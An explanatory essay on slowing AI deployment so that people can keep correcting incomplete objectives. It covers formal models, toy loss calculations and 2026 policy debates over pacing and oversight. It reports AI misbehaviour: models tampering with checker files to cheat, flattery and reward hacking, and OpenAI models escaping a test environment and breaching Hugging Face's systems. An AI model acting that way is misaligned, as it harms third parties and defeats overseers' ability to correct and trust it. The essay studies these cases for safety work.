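# Slowing AI deployment so that people can keep correcting its objectives

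## Why the speed of an AI system matters when its goal is incomplete

Most AI systems work toward an objective, which is a score, a reward or a set of written rules that stands for what people want from them. An incomplete objective leaves out some of the things people care about. Designers seldom do this on purpose. Some things are hard to measure, and others come to mind only after something has gone wrong. A video service, for example, can count every click but has no way to measure whether viewers come away better informed, so its engineers train the ranking system on clicks. Clicks are then the proxy, the measurable stand-in that the system optimizes. The optimizer is whatever pushes the proxy up, which may be a training process, a model already in use or a group of AI agents.

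People usually repair an incomplete objective by watching what the system does, noticing what has suffered, and changing the goal, the reward or the rules. Engineers often do this by hand over many rounds. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proposes a way to automate part of the work. People compare the behavior that a faulty reward produces with the behavior of a reference system, and an algorithm then corrects the reward only where it had scored bad behavior too highly. Revision takes time with either method. The review interval is the time between opportunities to revise the objective, including the time needed to notice and fix a fault. During that interval, the optimizer keeps optimizing for the old goal.

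In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) traced much of the danger of learning machines to the fact that they run far faster than the people who must judge them. One of his examples was a bottle factory that runs for maximum output. Its owner goes bankrupt on unsalable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. The factory works properly throughout, and the owner could have stopped it on any day of those six months.

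### How an optimizer drains what its goal omits

Optimizing a proxy harms the things it omits, rather than just neglecting them, when they need the same resources. For example, a slot on the screen that goes to clickbait cannot go to anything else. More generally, the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014) that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, objects that this claim is not obviously true. It probably holds when the system maximizes something and drives it to values that would not arise naturally, but it is less clear when the system only has to reach some ordinary, plausible value.

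Current language models optimize hard enough for the effect to appear. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, lists padded answers, flattery and fabricated reasoning among the results of training on imperfect scores. *What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of lessons from reinforcement learning, describes a search agent whose reward gave separate points for searching a lot, for citations that looked well grounded and for correct formatting. The training score and the agent's real accuracy rose together at first, so anyone judging the reward by its early results would have approved it. Later, with the score at about 0.50, the share of exactly correct answers on held-out questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

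### The model of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) shows when this kind of drain becomes ruinous and when revising the objective prevents it. In the paper's model, the world has L attributes that people value. A state s is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute, and utility U(s) rises whenever any attribute rises. A state is physically possible if it satisfies the constraint C(s) ≤ 0. C also rises with every attribute, so more of one eventually means less of another. Each attribute has a minimum value.

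People in the model cannot change the world directly, so they act through a robot, the paper's word for any AI agent. They give it a proxy that covers only J of the L attributes. The robot changes the state continuously, stays within the constraint, and pushes the proxy toward its highest attainable value. These are the only assumptions about how the robot behaves.

If this process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its floor. Otherwise, the robot could still score higher by lowering an omitted attribute a little and using the freed resources to raise one that the proxy includes, so the process would not have settled.

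Driving an omitted attribute to its minimum need not be a disaster, since that minimum may be acceptable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found two conditions under which indefinite optimization pushes utility below any given level. First, for every level of utility u, the set of states that are both possible and at least as good as u must be compact, that is, closed and bounded. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or worse than u. Second, at least one omitted attribute must have a low enough minimum. When both conditions hold, the result applies to every incomplete proxy and every optimization method. Given some technical assumptions, the first condition holds if every attribute has diminishing returns, meaning that the utility it yields per unit of resource keeps falling as the attribute grows and tends to zero.

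The paper's example is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100. The best division gives 5 to each, for a total of 20. Suppose the proxy covers only revenue and engagement, and the other two can't fall below zero. Optimization then ends with about 7.1 each for revenue and engagement and zero for diversity and well-being, a total of about 14.1. A service that starts out high in both diversity and well-being gains utility at first, because revenue and engagement have value, and then loses it.

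In the second half of the paper, people can intervene at fixed intervals of length δ. Each time, they look at everything that has happened so far and then switch the robot off, keep its proxy or replace the proxy. This alone doesn't guarantee any gain, because a robot might destroy a huge amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny increase in the proxy. The best guaranteed outcome is therefore a gain of zero, from switching the robot off at once. A speed limit would not change this either, since a slow and wasteful robot still does harm, though less per day.

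Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add the assumption that the robot is efficient, meaning it takes from omitted attributes only what it needs to improve the proxy. More exactly, it never moves to a state if another possible state scores at least as well on the proxy, changes no attribute by more, and changes at least one by less. People must also choose the proxy well. They include the J attributes with the highest sensitivity, which is the utility gained per unit of resource used on an attribute, or (∂U/∂sᵢ) ÷ (∂C/∂sᵢ), and treat the others as fixed at their present values. Under these conditions, any efficient gain in the proxy also increases utility within some neighborhood of the current state.

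The result on updating depends on how far the optimizer can move within that neighborhood. Let ε be the optimizer's maximum speed, the rate at which it changes the state as a whole. In the time δ between two updates, it can move at most ε × δ. If every state within that distance is in the safe neighborhood, utility is certain to rise. People can then choose a new proxy and repeat the step until the J + 1 most sensitive attributes are equally sensitive.

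The guarantee assumes that utility and the constraint are smooth and suitably curved, that people know what they currently care about most, that a new proxy takes effect as soon as they issue it, and that the robot does not interfere with the update. The theorem shows that speed and review interval affect the result only through their product, though it does not specify the size of the neighborhood.

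### Speed times interval: an illustration

A toy example, not meant to model any real system, shows how the loss depends on the optimizer's speed multiplied by the time before review. Suppose value is a × b, where a and b share a fixed budget of 10, and the proxy rewards only a. Value is highest at (5, 5), where it is 25. If the optimizer starts there and shifts v units a day from b to a for T days before anyone reviews it, a becomes 5 + vT, b becomes 5 − vT, and value falls to 25 − (vT)².

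| Speed v (units a day) | Review interval T (days) | vT | Value at review | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 24 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 16 | 9 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 16 | 9 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 25 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 25 |

The loss here grows with the square of vT, the speed of optimization multiplied by the time between reviews, so either halving the speed or reviewing twice as often cuts the loss to a quarter. A developer with quick, reliable review therefore has less reason to slow down than one without it.

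The closer the starting point is to the best balance, the less the system can safely move without supervision. From (2, 8), where value is 16, a shift of x units toward a gives 16 + 6x − x². Value climbs to 25 at x = 3 and stays above its starting level until x = 6, so any vT below 6 leaves people better off. The same calculation gives a limit of 2 units from (4, 6) and zero from (5, 5). Moving slowly also delays the benefit. From (2, 8), the system takes three days to reach the best point at one unit a day, but only one day at three units a day. Economists who model adoption under uncertainty try to weigh that delay against the harm avoided.

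One can also rearrange the formula to estimate how long a system can safely run alone. In *Minimal Oversight*, Azevedo (2026) does this for chains of AI models that check one another's work. The expected time before people must intervene is a quality buffer divided by drift, the rate at which quality declines. The buffer is the best quality the chain can reach, minus the minimum acceptable quality and a penalty for the complexity of the workflow. With a buffer of 0.10 and a drift of 0.01 a week, the expected time is ten weeks, or five if the drift doubles. Azevedo, an independent researcher, derives this result from an approximation that assumes constant drift, and many of the problems with vT arise when drift is not constant.

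### Where the trade breaks down

The toy example assumes that a review puts everything back. Suppose instead that reviewers can stop the drift but cannot turn a back into b, and that similar faults keep recurring. Five episodes of one unit each then take value from 25 to 24, 21, 16, 9 and 0, even though every review comes on time. With full restoration, value would never drop below 24. The whole argument therefore requires drift to be reversible. When it isn't, the total drift matters more than the size of any single episode.

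How much people can undo varies widely, even within one system. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) considers a faulty instruction in a prompt that many later conversations share. The fault can spoil a whole class of answers. Because the instruction is text, engineers can inspect it, compare versions and roll it back, but they can't recall the answers that people have already acted on. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that similar losses may be temporary in one setting and permanent in another, depending on what remains to rebuild with. Its central concern about delegating decisions to AI is that people might permanently lose the means of revising objectives, after which no value of T would help.

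Sudden jumps cause a different problem, because reviewers set the review interval T according to the speed they have seen. If the drift has been 0.1 units a day, a ten-day interval seems to risk a loss of only 1. But if the speed jumps to 5 units a day the morning after a review, everything is lost by the next day.

A model can quickly learn to exploit an incomplete goal during training. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models arithmetic puzzles along with the program that checks the answers, so a model could pass either by solving the puzzle or by tampering with the files. They first trained the models on about 15,600 worked solutions from a stronger model, roughly 1.2% of which cheated, and then applied reinforcement learning that rewarded passing the check. Cheating began near zero, but within 100 training steps models were learning to exploit the check. Two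 of them, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, peaked at cheating rates of 80–90% while their real problem-solving got worse. Llama 3.1 8B hardly cheated after the same preparation, so the jump is not inevitable, but it is hard to forecast from the low cheating rate early in training.

According to *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), models learn to predict what the proxy will reward before they begin to exploit it in a sustained way, so reviewers may be able to test for this early warning sign. Repair looks less promising, because when the researchers blocked some loopholes in the same experiments, the models moved on to the ones that remained.

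T is the time until people find and fix a fault, so it keeps growing while a fault goes unnoticed, however often they hold reviews. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has published accounts of two faults that differ mainly in how quickly people noticed them. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses. The company released the update on April 25, 2025 and began to withdraw it on April 28. Users quickly noticed what the company's tests had missed. According to The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update*, neither the usual evaluations nor small trials with users had revealed the problem, although some experts had been uneasy about the model's style.

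The other fault was harmless and lasted much longer. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes how its models, starting with GPT-5.1, began mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors because the reward for a "Nerdy" personality setting happened to favor such creatures. The habit grew across several generations of models without lowering any evaluation score or causing a spike in any training measure. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that mentions of goblins rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and that the Nerdy setting accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. OpenAI retired the setting in March 2026. Goblins are easy to spot once someone looks, but a slight bias in medical or financial advice could spread the same way and be much harder to see.

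Correcting an AI system's errors can hide how often it makes them. In one of Azevedo's worked examples, an AI system gets 67% of its tasks right, and a checker catches and fixes 70% of the errors. The finished work is then 90% correct, and managers who see only that work will trust the system far more than they should. Wiener compared people in this position to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because he cannot feel where his limbs are.

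### Limiting capability is not the same as limiting speed

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) appears to offer a mathematical case for slowing AI down. It studies an agent whose reward depends only on outcomes and is never revised. It proves, under simplifying assumptions about how rewards vary across outcomes, that a highly capable agent of this kind avoids catastrophe only if its designers supply an enormous amount of information about what they want. For an agent that maintains software over a long period, the paper's rough estimate is millions or billions of terabytes. The danger comes from the agent's competence, since random or simple behavior is safe under the same conditions.

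The third theorem, called Goldilocks' Law, concerns an agent whose optimization is restrained. A parameter λ sets the optimization pressure. The lower λ is, the closer the agent stays to the best policy available to someone who knows nothing about the environment or the designer's wishes. For any amount of information about those wishes, however small, there is a proxy using no more than that amount, and a level of pressure, with which the agent does better on average than the uninformed policy. This holds as long as the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in how well they turn out.

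This proves that a good setting exists, but it gives no method for finding the setting and does not show that a given real proxy becomes safe under restraint. The proof also does not involve time. In the toy example, lowering the pressure corresponds to limiting the total distance the optimizer moves. An optimizer that halts after one unit leaves a value of 24, whether it took an hour or a year, while one that moves at 0.1 units a day with no limit and no review still reaches zero on day 50. Slowness has value only if people use the time to revise the objective. Marklund and colleagues leave continual revision to future work, though they expect it to do better than an objective fixed in advance. They explain that revision has to be continual because there are too many possible failures to list beforehand, even though designers can patch any particular failure once they have identified it.

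### Four ways of slowing

Revising an AI system's objective takes longer than stopping a single action. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, in which a person halts or corrects one output before it does harm, from systemic oversight, in which people retrain or redesign the system, often using data from days or weeks of use. The main proposals for slowing AI mix the two kinds of oversight. These proposals apply to use inside companies as well as by the public, because a model that a developer uses internally, for instance to help build its next model, is already deployed.

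- A staged rollout releases a system to a small group first and widens access in steps, which lowers v, since the system changes less of the world each day while few people use it.
- An autonomy cap limits what an AI agent may do, or how long it may run, before a person becomes involved, so that it lowers v when it restricts actions and shortens T when it restricts running time.
- Human sign-off requires a named person to approve an action before it takes effect, which brings T close to zero for the actions it covers, provided that the person can recognize a bad one.
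- Pacing deliberately limits how fast developers build, internally use or release more capable models, often through a waiting period (a fixed delay between finishing a model and putting it to a given use), and it lowers v from one generation of models to the next.

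## The case for slowing down so that correction keeps up

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of the companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their time, published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and several founders of Anthropic.

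The signatories asked the US government to back international work on technical and political ways to control the speed of automated AI research, so that people could buy time later if they chose to. They did not ask for a slowdown itself. They argued that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody yet has the means to slow everyone together. Some signatories went further in personal comments, including Leo Gao of OpenAI, who wrote that the world must coordinate to slow the race.

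In September one of the signatories, Anthropic's chief executive, called for an actual slowdown. Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing harm can catch up. He had called substantial slowing "fundamentally untenable" in an earlier essay.

### The argument step by step

The argument starts from the claim that people get better at understanding and overseeing AI only gradually. Evaluators must design tests, run them and interpret the results. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), from the AI evaluation group METR, reported that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Outside review takes months even when a company cooperates. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's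 Risk Report* (2026) assessed the models Anthropic had on July 15 and appeared on November 5, sixteen weeks later. Governments are slower still. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to greet another tree.

AI capabilities, meanwhile, are improving faster than they used to because AI does part of the research. The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure as low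 as 1.3 or as high as 3 would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speedup.

There is reason for some caution about these numbers. When METR included models from all developers, the speedup fell to 1.4 times. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster researchers would have to improve their methods for the rate of capability growth to double. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Capability grows when developers add computing power or find methods that use it more efficiently. If each supplied half of the earlier growth, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast for the total rate to double, since 0.5 + (3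 × 0.5) = 2. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

Better methods come from researchers' labor and from experiments. If the two matter equally, progress in methods rises with the square root of labor, so progressing two to three times as fast requires labor to be four to nine times as productive. Faster progress also uses up easy discoveries sooner, so Cotra puts the present multiple for labor at about ten. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

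However, safety researchers use the same AI tools, so a gap opens only if those tools help capability researchers more than they help safety researchers. METR's headline figure measures only capability, so this part of the argument still rests largely on judgment.

If the gap does exist, each review interval covers more change. A developer working twice as fast makes as much progress during an eleven-week review as it used to make in twenty-two weeks. In the previous section's toy example, doubling the speed without changing the interval quadruples the loss. Faults can also pass from one model to the next, as the tendency to mention goblins did at OpenAI, and this matters more when models help build their successors.

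Faults don't necessarily pile up, because if each new model behaves better than the last, faster replacement removes faults sooner. Amodei's version of the argument avoids this problem because it requires only that the same fault do more damage in a more capable system. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, made a similar point in a comment on the employees' statement. He said that every couple of weeks, new models raise the consequences of misuse and misalignment, and that the margin for error may shrink.

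The last step is that people can use the extra time to correct AI's objectives better. Supporters disagree about this step more than any other, and it has the least direct evidence.

### Amodei's two reasons and three steps

Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. One was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building more capable AI systems. He wrote that it had drastically sped up AI progress since roughly the summer of 2026 and could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results.

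The other was an incident in which OpenAI's models got out of their test environment during internal testing and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that nobody at OpenAI had directed the models to do this, and that nobody there knew about it for several days. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* describes it as the most severe activity of its kind that the company has found in its models, and attributes it to models resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

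The incident fits the pattern of an incomplete objective. The models pursued success at a task, and their goal did not include respecting other people's property. The model mainly responsible was for internal research only, so limits on public release would not have prevented the intrusion.

No one was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal. But Amodei feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable group of agents with similar flaws might be able to cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He gave no calculation to support this figure. He also noted that similar but less severe incidents had happened at other companies, including Anthropic.

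His plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators lasting access like that of employees. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess training as well as finished models. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once and called on governments to require it of other companies.
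- **Coordination among democracies.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some forms of this are legally difficult and would need government support.
- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones as far as they can, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

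Embedded evaluators shorten the review interval, because someone outside the company's chain of command may notice a fault earlier, and they make it possible to check a promise to slow down. Without them, the public depends on a company's own reports. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, highlighted Amodei's admission about Anthropic's long safety documents that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Evaluators do not slow anything by themselves, so any reduction in speed would have to come from the agreements between companies and between states. Amodei stressed that pacing would not mean halting training or technical progress.

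### What people would do with the time

Amodei believes that slowing AI "made little sense" in 2023, because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. He wrote that examining them to study the risks of later systems was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models show the relevant failures, so researchers can learn from them. He thinks an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of serious failure.

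The best-known pause proposal of 2023 included a plan for using the time. In March, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. The signatories also wanted developers and governments to speed up work on regulators, auditing, liability rules and public funding for safety research. Little of this work required models capable of deception, so Amodei's objection applies to experiments on models but mostly not to building institutions.

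Later events give some support to both sides. The laboratories did not pause, and forty months later the employees' statement still described a world without the technical and governance tools to set a pace. That suggests there was useful work to do in 2023, but also that time alone doesn't get it done.

Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, made a different case before either of them. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), she asked why people who feared that a machine might destroy the world so rarely considered not building it, at least while the danger remained unclear. On this view, a delay has some value even if researchers learn little during it, because the dangerous system does not exist in the meantime. Grace did not endorse any particular slowdown, but she argued that the idea deserved serious thought and that the first guess about whether to slow down should be "probably".

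Grace's main evidence was that societies often hold back valuable technologies over safety or ethics. Examples include nuclear energy, human cloning and some early work with recombinant DNA, on which researchers organized a moratorium. The US also banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. The ban shows that this kind of restraint is possible but can also do great harm.

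Grace also listed an objection close to Amodei's later position. Safety work may be most useful just before dangerous AI arrives, so the best plan might be to get as near to it as possible and then stop. This plan depends on people knowing how near they are, and in November 2026 they did not agree. Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration of research by AI. Cotra, reading METR's assessment, thought the company had already crossed it. In its review of Anthropic's risk report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already passed the company's early warning threshold.

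Amodei's comparison with bacteria may also apply to the models of 2026. If the models of 2023 were too simple for people to learn about those of 2026 by studying them, the same may be true of the models of 2026 and those of 2028. He could answer that models already show the failures that matter when they cheat and attack computer systems. Researchers can partly test this by developing a remedy on one generation of models and checking whether it still works on the next.

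Slowing AI development helps correction only to the extent that correction slows less than capability does, and research on correction may slow too. Suppose, for illustration, that new models introduce ten serious faults a month and researchers fix six, so the backlog grows by four. If developers halve their pace, five faults arrive each month, and researchers who still fix six start to clear the backlog. But if researchers depend on new models as subjects and assistants, their output may also halve, to three. The backlog would then grow by two a month, and it would be just as large by the time developers reached a given level of capability.

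There is little evidence so far. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed its Astra model in September 2026 to strengthen safeguards and meet a cybersecurity threshold. A company can evidently use a delay for specific safety work, though this example doesn't show how much safer the model became.

The Hugging Face incident is less encouraging. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI saw warning signs in late May and let the evaluation continue. The news became public only in the second half of July. Staff had several weeks to act, so slower development would not have helped unless someone had also been required to respond. A rule requiring staff to stop the test when they saw a warning sign might have helped more than an extra month.

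Evaluators could gather better evidence by studying the same model for six months and recording when they found each serious fault. This would show how quickly the benefit of extra time falls. If nearly all the faults appeared in the first three weeks, a year's delay would help little. To test whether a delay also improves repair, outside evaluators could run secret tests before and after it, and compare the results with those for a similar model released on the usual schedule. The tests must stay secret because a model can switch to loopholes that nobody has listed.

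### Who should set the pace, and how far to go

Many people who want AI to slow down do not want AI companies to decide how. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted that Amodei was sincere but objected that his plan would leave the industry to regulate itself. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replied that bank supervisors are there because the government requires them and enforces the requirement with heavy fines. He predicted that evaluators who lack that backing and earn a fraction of what Anthropic's engineers earn will eventually either apply for jobs at Anthropic or be outmatched by its staff. He compared them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse.

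METR's work at Anthropic partly tests this objection. METR took no payment from the company, according to Bot Mutiny, although it used free access to Anthropic's models. It also publicly questioned whether Anthropic had already crossed a threshold, which a captured evaluator would be less likely to do. But its team amounted to about two and a half full-time people, and Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted something, but could describe it only in general terms. It also had no power to make the company stop. The evidence therefore supports Karpf more on power than on independence of judgment.

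Amodei has since moved closer to his critics by asking for binding rules. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines federal legislation that would cover risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and the pace of the frontier as a whole. Amodei wants states to be free to go further in most areas and does not want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agreed on both points but called Anthropic's idea of good practice "woefully inadequate". Karpf's other complaint, that Amodei favors the kinds of regulation that give Anthropic an advantage, applies to a law as much as to a voluntary promise. Lawmakers could address it by writing the requirements themselves rather than starting from what Anthropic already does.

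Legislation is also slow. In *Three Approaches to Slowing AI Down*, the management scholar Davenport, who wants fewer data centers and less frequent model releases, thought federal regulation unlikely for several years and advised people to approach state officials instead. He cited a survey in which 70% of AI experts named a major AI accident as the most likely trigger for change. A legislature that acts only after an accident can't be the main means of catching faults early, but it can give a regulator standing authority to delay systems without a new law for each decision.

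In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill that would both slow AI deployment and ban artificial superintelligence. It would create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence, pause work on the most advanced systems until the department had set safety rules, and then require federal approval before deployment. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison and that the bill was unlikely to pass Congress. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it. Earlier that month, Sanders had said that the future of humanity should not rest with "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs" (Walker, 2026, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*).

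The bill would permanently prohibit superintelligence, which it defines as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability or is capable enough to plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. A statement that the Future of Life Institute organized in October 2025 had called for a ban only until there was broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be developed safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. This conditional ban is compatible with the argument for giving correction time to keep up, because development could resume once the conditions were met.

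People who favor a ban doubt that correction can keep up at any speed. The mathematician Olle Häggström compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He wrote that Amodei proposed slowing to about 50 km/h, although the driver needed to stop. After Anthropic announced a 14-day waiting period, Häggström (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that 85 km/h would have been a fairer figure. Driving slowly helps only if the driver can see the edge in time to brake. Similarly, a shorter review interval would not help if the first serious failure of a superintelligent system were irreversible.

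Amodei rejected the general idea of stopping as neither feasible nor desirable. He argued that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and that the benefits would be lost, and he believed that developers could make AI safe. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever concluded that they could not. That promise depends on the company recognizing the danger in time, which Häggström doubts it can do.

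Enforcing a ban on superintelligence would require some of the same foresight, because a regulator cannot test whether a system exceeds human ability until someone has built it. The regulator would have to rely on forecasts or on a substitute measure, such as the amount of computing power used in training. The temporary pause in the Sanders bill would partly avoid this problem by stopping the most advanced work well before systems reach that level, but it would also delay systems that might have proved safe.

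## The case for releasing early and learning from use

Delaying a system also delays what people would learn by using it. Some developers and researchers think this drawback is large enough to reverse the argument for slowing down. Designers can't test for concerns that haven't occurred to them, and users bring problems, habits and circumstances that no test covers. On this view, people discover what an objective omits mainly through use, so delaying release also delays correcting the objective.

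Recent experience gives some support to releasing early. Users noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days, after OpenAI's tests had missed it. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, note that most observers did not foresee the spread of AI companions or "AI psychosis", delusions that seem to grow in long conversations with a flattering chatbot. Many people had instead predicted that AI would soon be used to manipulate elections, but this had not happened by then.

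### Iterative deployment at OpenAI

OpenAI calls its version of this view iterative deployment. The company releases a series of systems, each somewhat more capable than the last, and uses what it learns from each release to make the next one safer. *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which OpenAI published in February 2023, applied the idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems generally smarter than humans. It argued that a gradual transition would give people time to understand the systems, adapt the economy and write regulation. The company also wanted to avoid situations where society had only one chance to get things right.

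The practice may predate the statement. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* reports that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, argued that the gradual release of GPT-2 in 2019 already followed this philosophy.

OpenAI's 2023 statement treated early release as compatible with slowing down. The company wrote that it would significantly change its plans if the balance of benefits and harms shifted, for example because releases were helping malicious actors or speeding up an unsafe race. It also expected that developers would probably need to slow down together at critical moments.

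OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* later explained the reasoning behind the doctrine. The company had once expected AGI to arrive in a sudden leap, which developers could prepare for only by treating weak systems with exaggerated caution. It now expected a continuous series of increasingly useful systems. If each system resembles the next, people can learn about the next one by using the current one, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

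The argument depends on that resemblance, and OpenAI conceded that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. It also said that if a model's risks became unacceptable, it might restrict the model to trusted users, or release tools the model had developed but not the model itself.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, restated the company's principles in April 2026. Euronews' *OpenAI just changed its principals* (2026) quotes the new text on society's need to contend with "each successive level of AI capability". According to The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles*, OpenAI now promises to err on the side of caution when in doubt and to loosen restrictions only as evidence grows. Iterative deployment has become one of several parts of its approach to safety.

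In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist went further in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), which called for stronger safeguards and international coordination and included a section on pacing recursive self-improvement. That month, Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reported Altman's view that safety, rather than business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves.

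### The overhang argument

The 2023 statement also contains the basis of the overhang argument, which holds that withholding AI systems makes their eventual arrival more dangerous. Suppose a company's research adds one unit of capability a month. If the company releases a model every month, the public gets twelve small changes in a year. If it releases nothing for a year, it builds up an overhang of twelve units of unreleased capability.

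Meanwhile, schools, employers and security teams adapt only to the old system, and nobody outside the company finds the faults in the new ones. Then the company ends the delay, perhaps because a rival has released something similar or because it needs the revenue. All twelve units arrive together, and people must deal with a year's worth of faults at once, in a much more powerful system, without having practiced on milder versions. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* gives the positive case, which is that people prepare better when change is gradual and they have concrete AIs to think about.

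In the toy example from the first section, if the loss grows with the square of the change between corrections, twelve steps of one unit produce a total loss of 12, while one step of twelve units produces a loss of 144. The smaller loss depends on people finding and repairing each month's faults before the next release, because uncorrected steps add up to the same large change.

The argument applies most directly to a company that finishes models and then withholds them, and less to one that builds more slowly and so has less unreleased capability. A pause in training can still create another kind of overhang. Chips and training methods may keep improving during the pause, so the first models trained afterwards could be much stronger than the last ones trained before it.

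Internal use makes the problem worse, because a company can build its next model using one that outsiders have not been able to study. Supporters of early release and supporters of slowing down both have reason to object to this.

### When adoption is already slow

Some critics of slowdowns think slow adoption already provides the needed delay. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products, and adopting those products. Methods may improve quickly, but people and organizations take decades to change how they work. Electric power barely raised measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganize the work.

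The need for safety slows adoption further. Developers of self-driving cars improved them by driving, collecting data and driving again, but they could expand each round only as far as safety allowed. This took more than two decades. If all consequential uses of AI spread like this, people will have time to revise objectives even when the underlying models improve quickly.

Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to incomplete objectives. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a store as quickly as possible. If it broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with something important. A system that behaved well until it had gained power would not be caught this way. They regard such deception as an engineering problem, and expect advances in AI to also make it easier to detect.

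The argument for slowing deployment can fail, as its proponents' own account of social media shows. Recommendation systems spread over many years, which gave time to correct them, but people could not agree on what needed correcting. Researchers still dispute how much harm these systems cause, and regulators have been slow to act.

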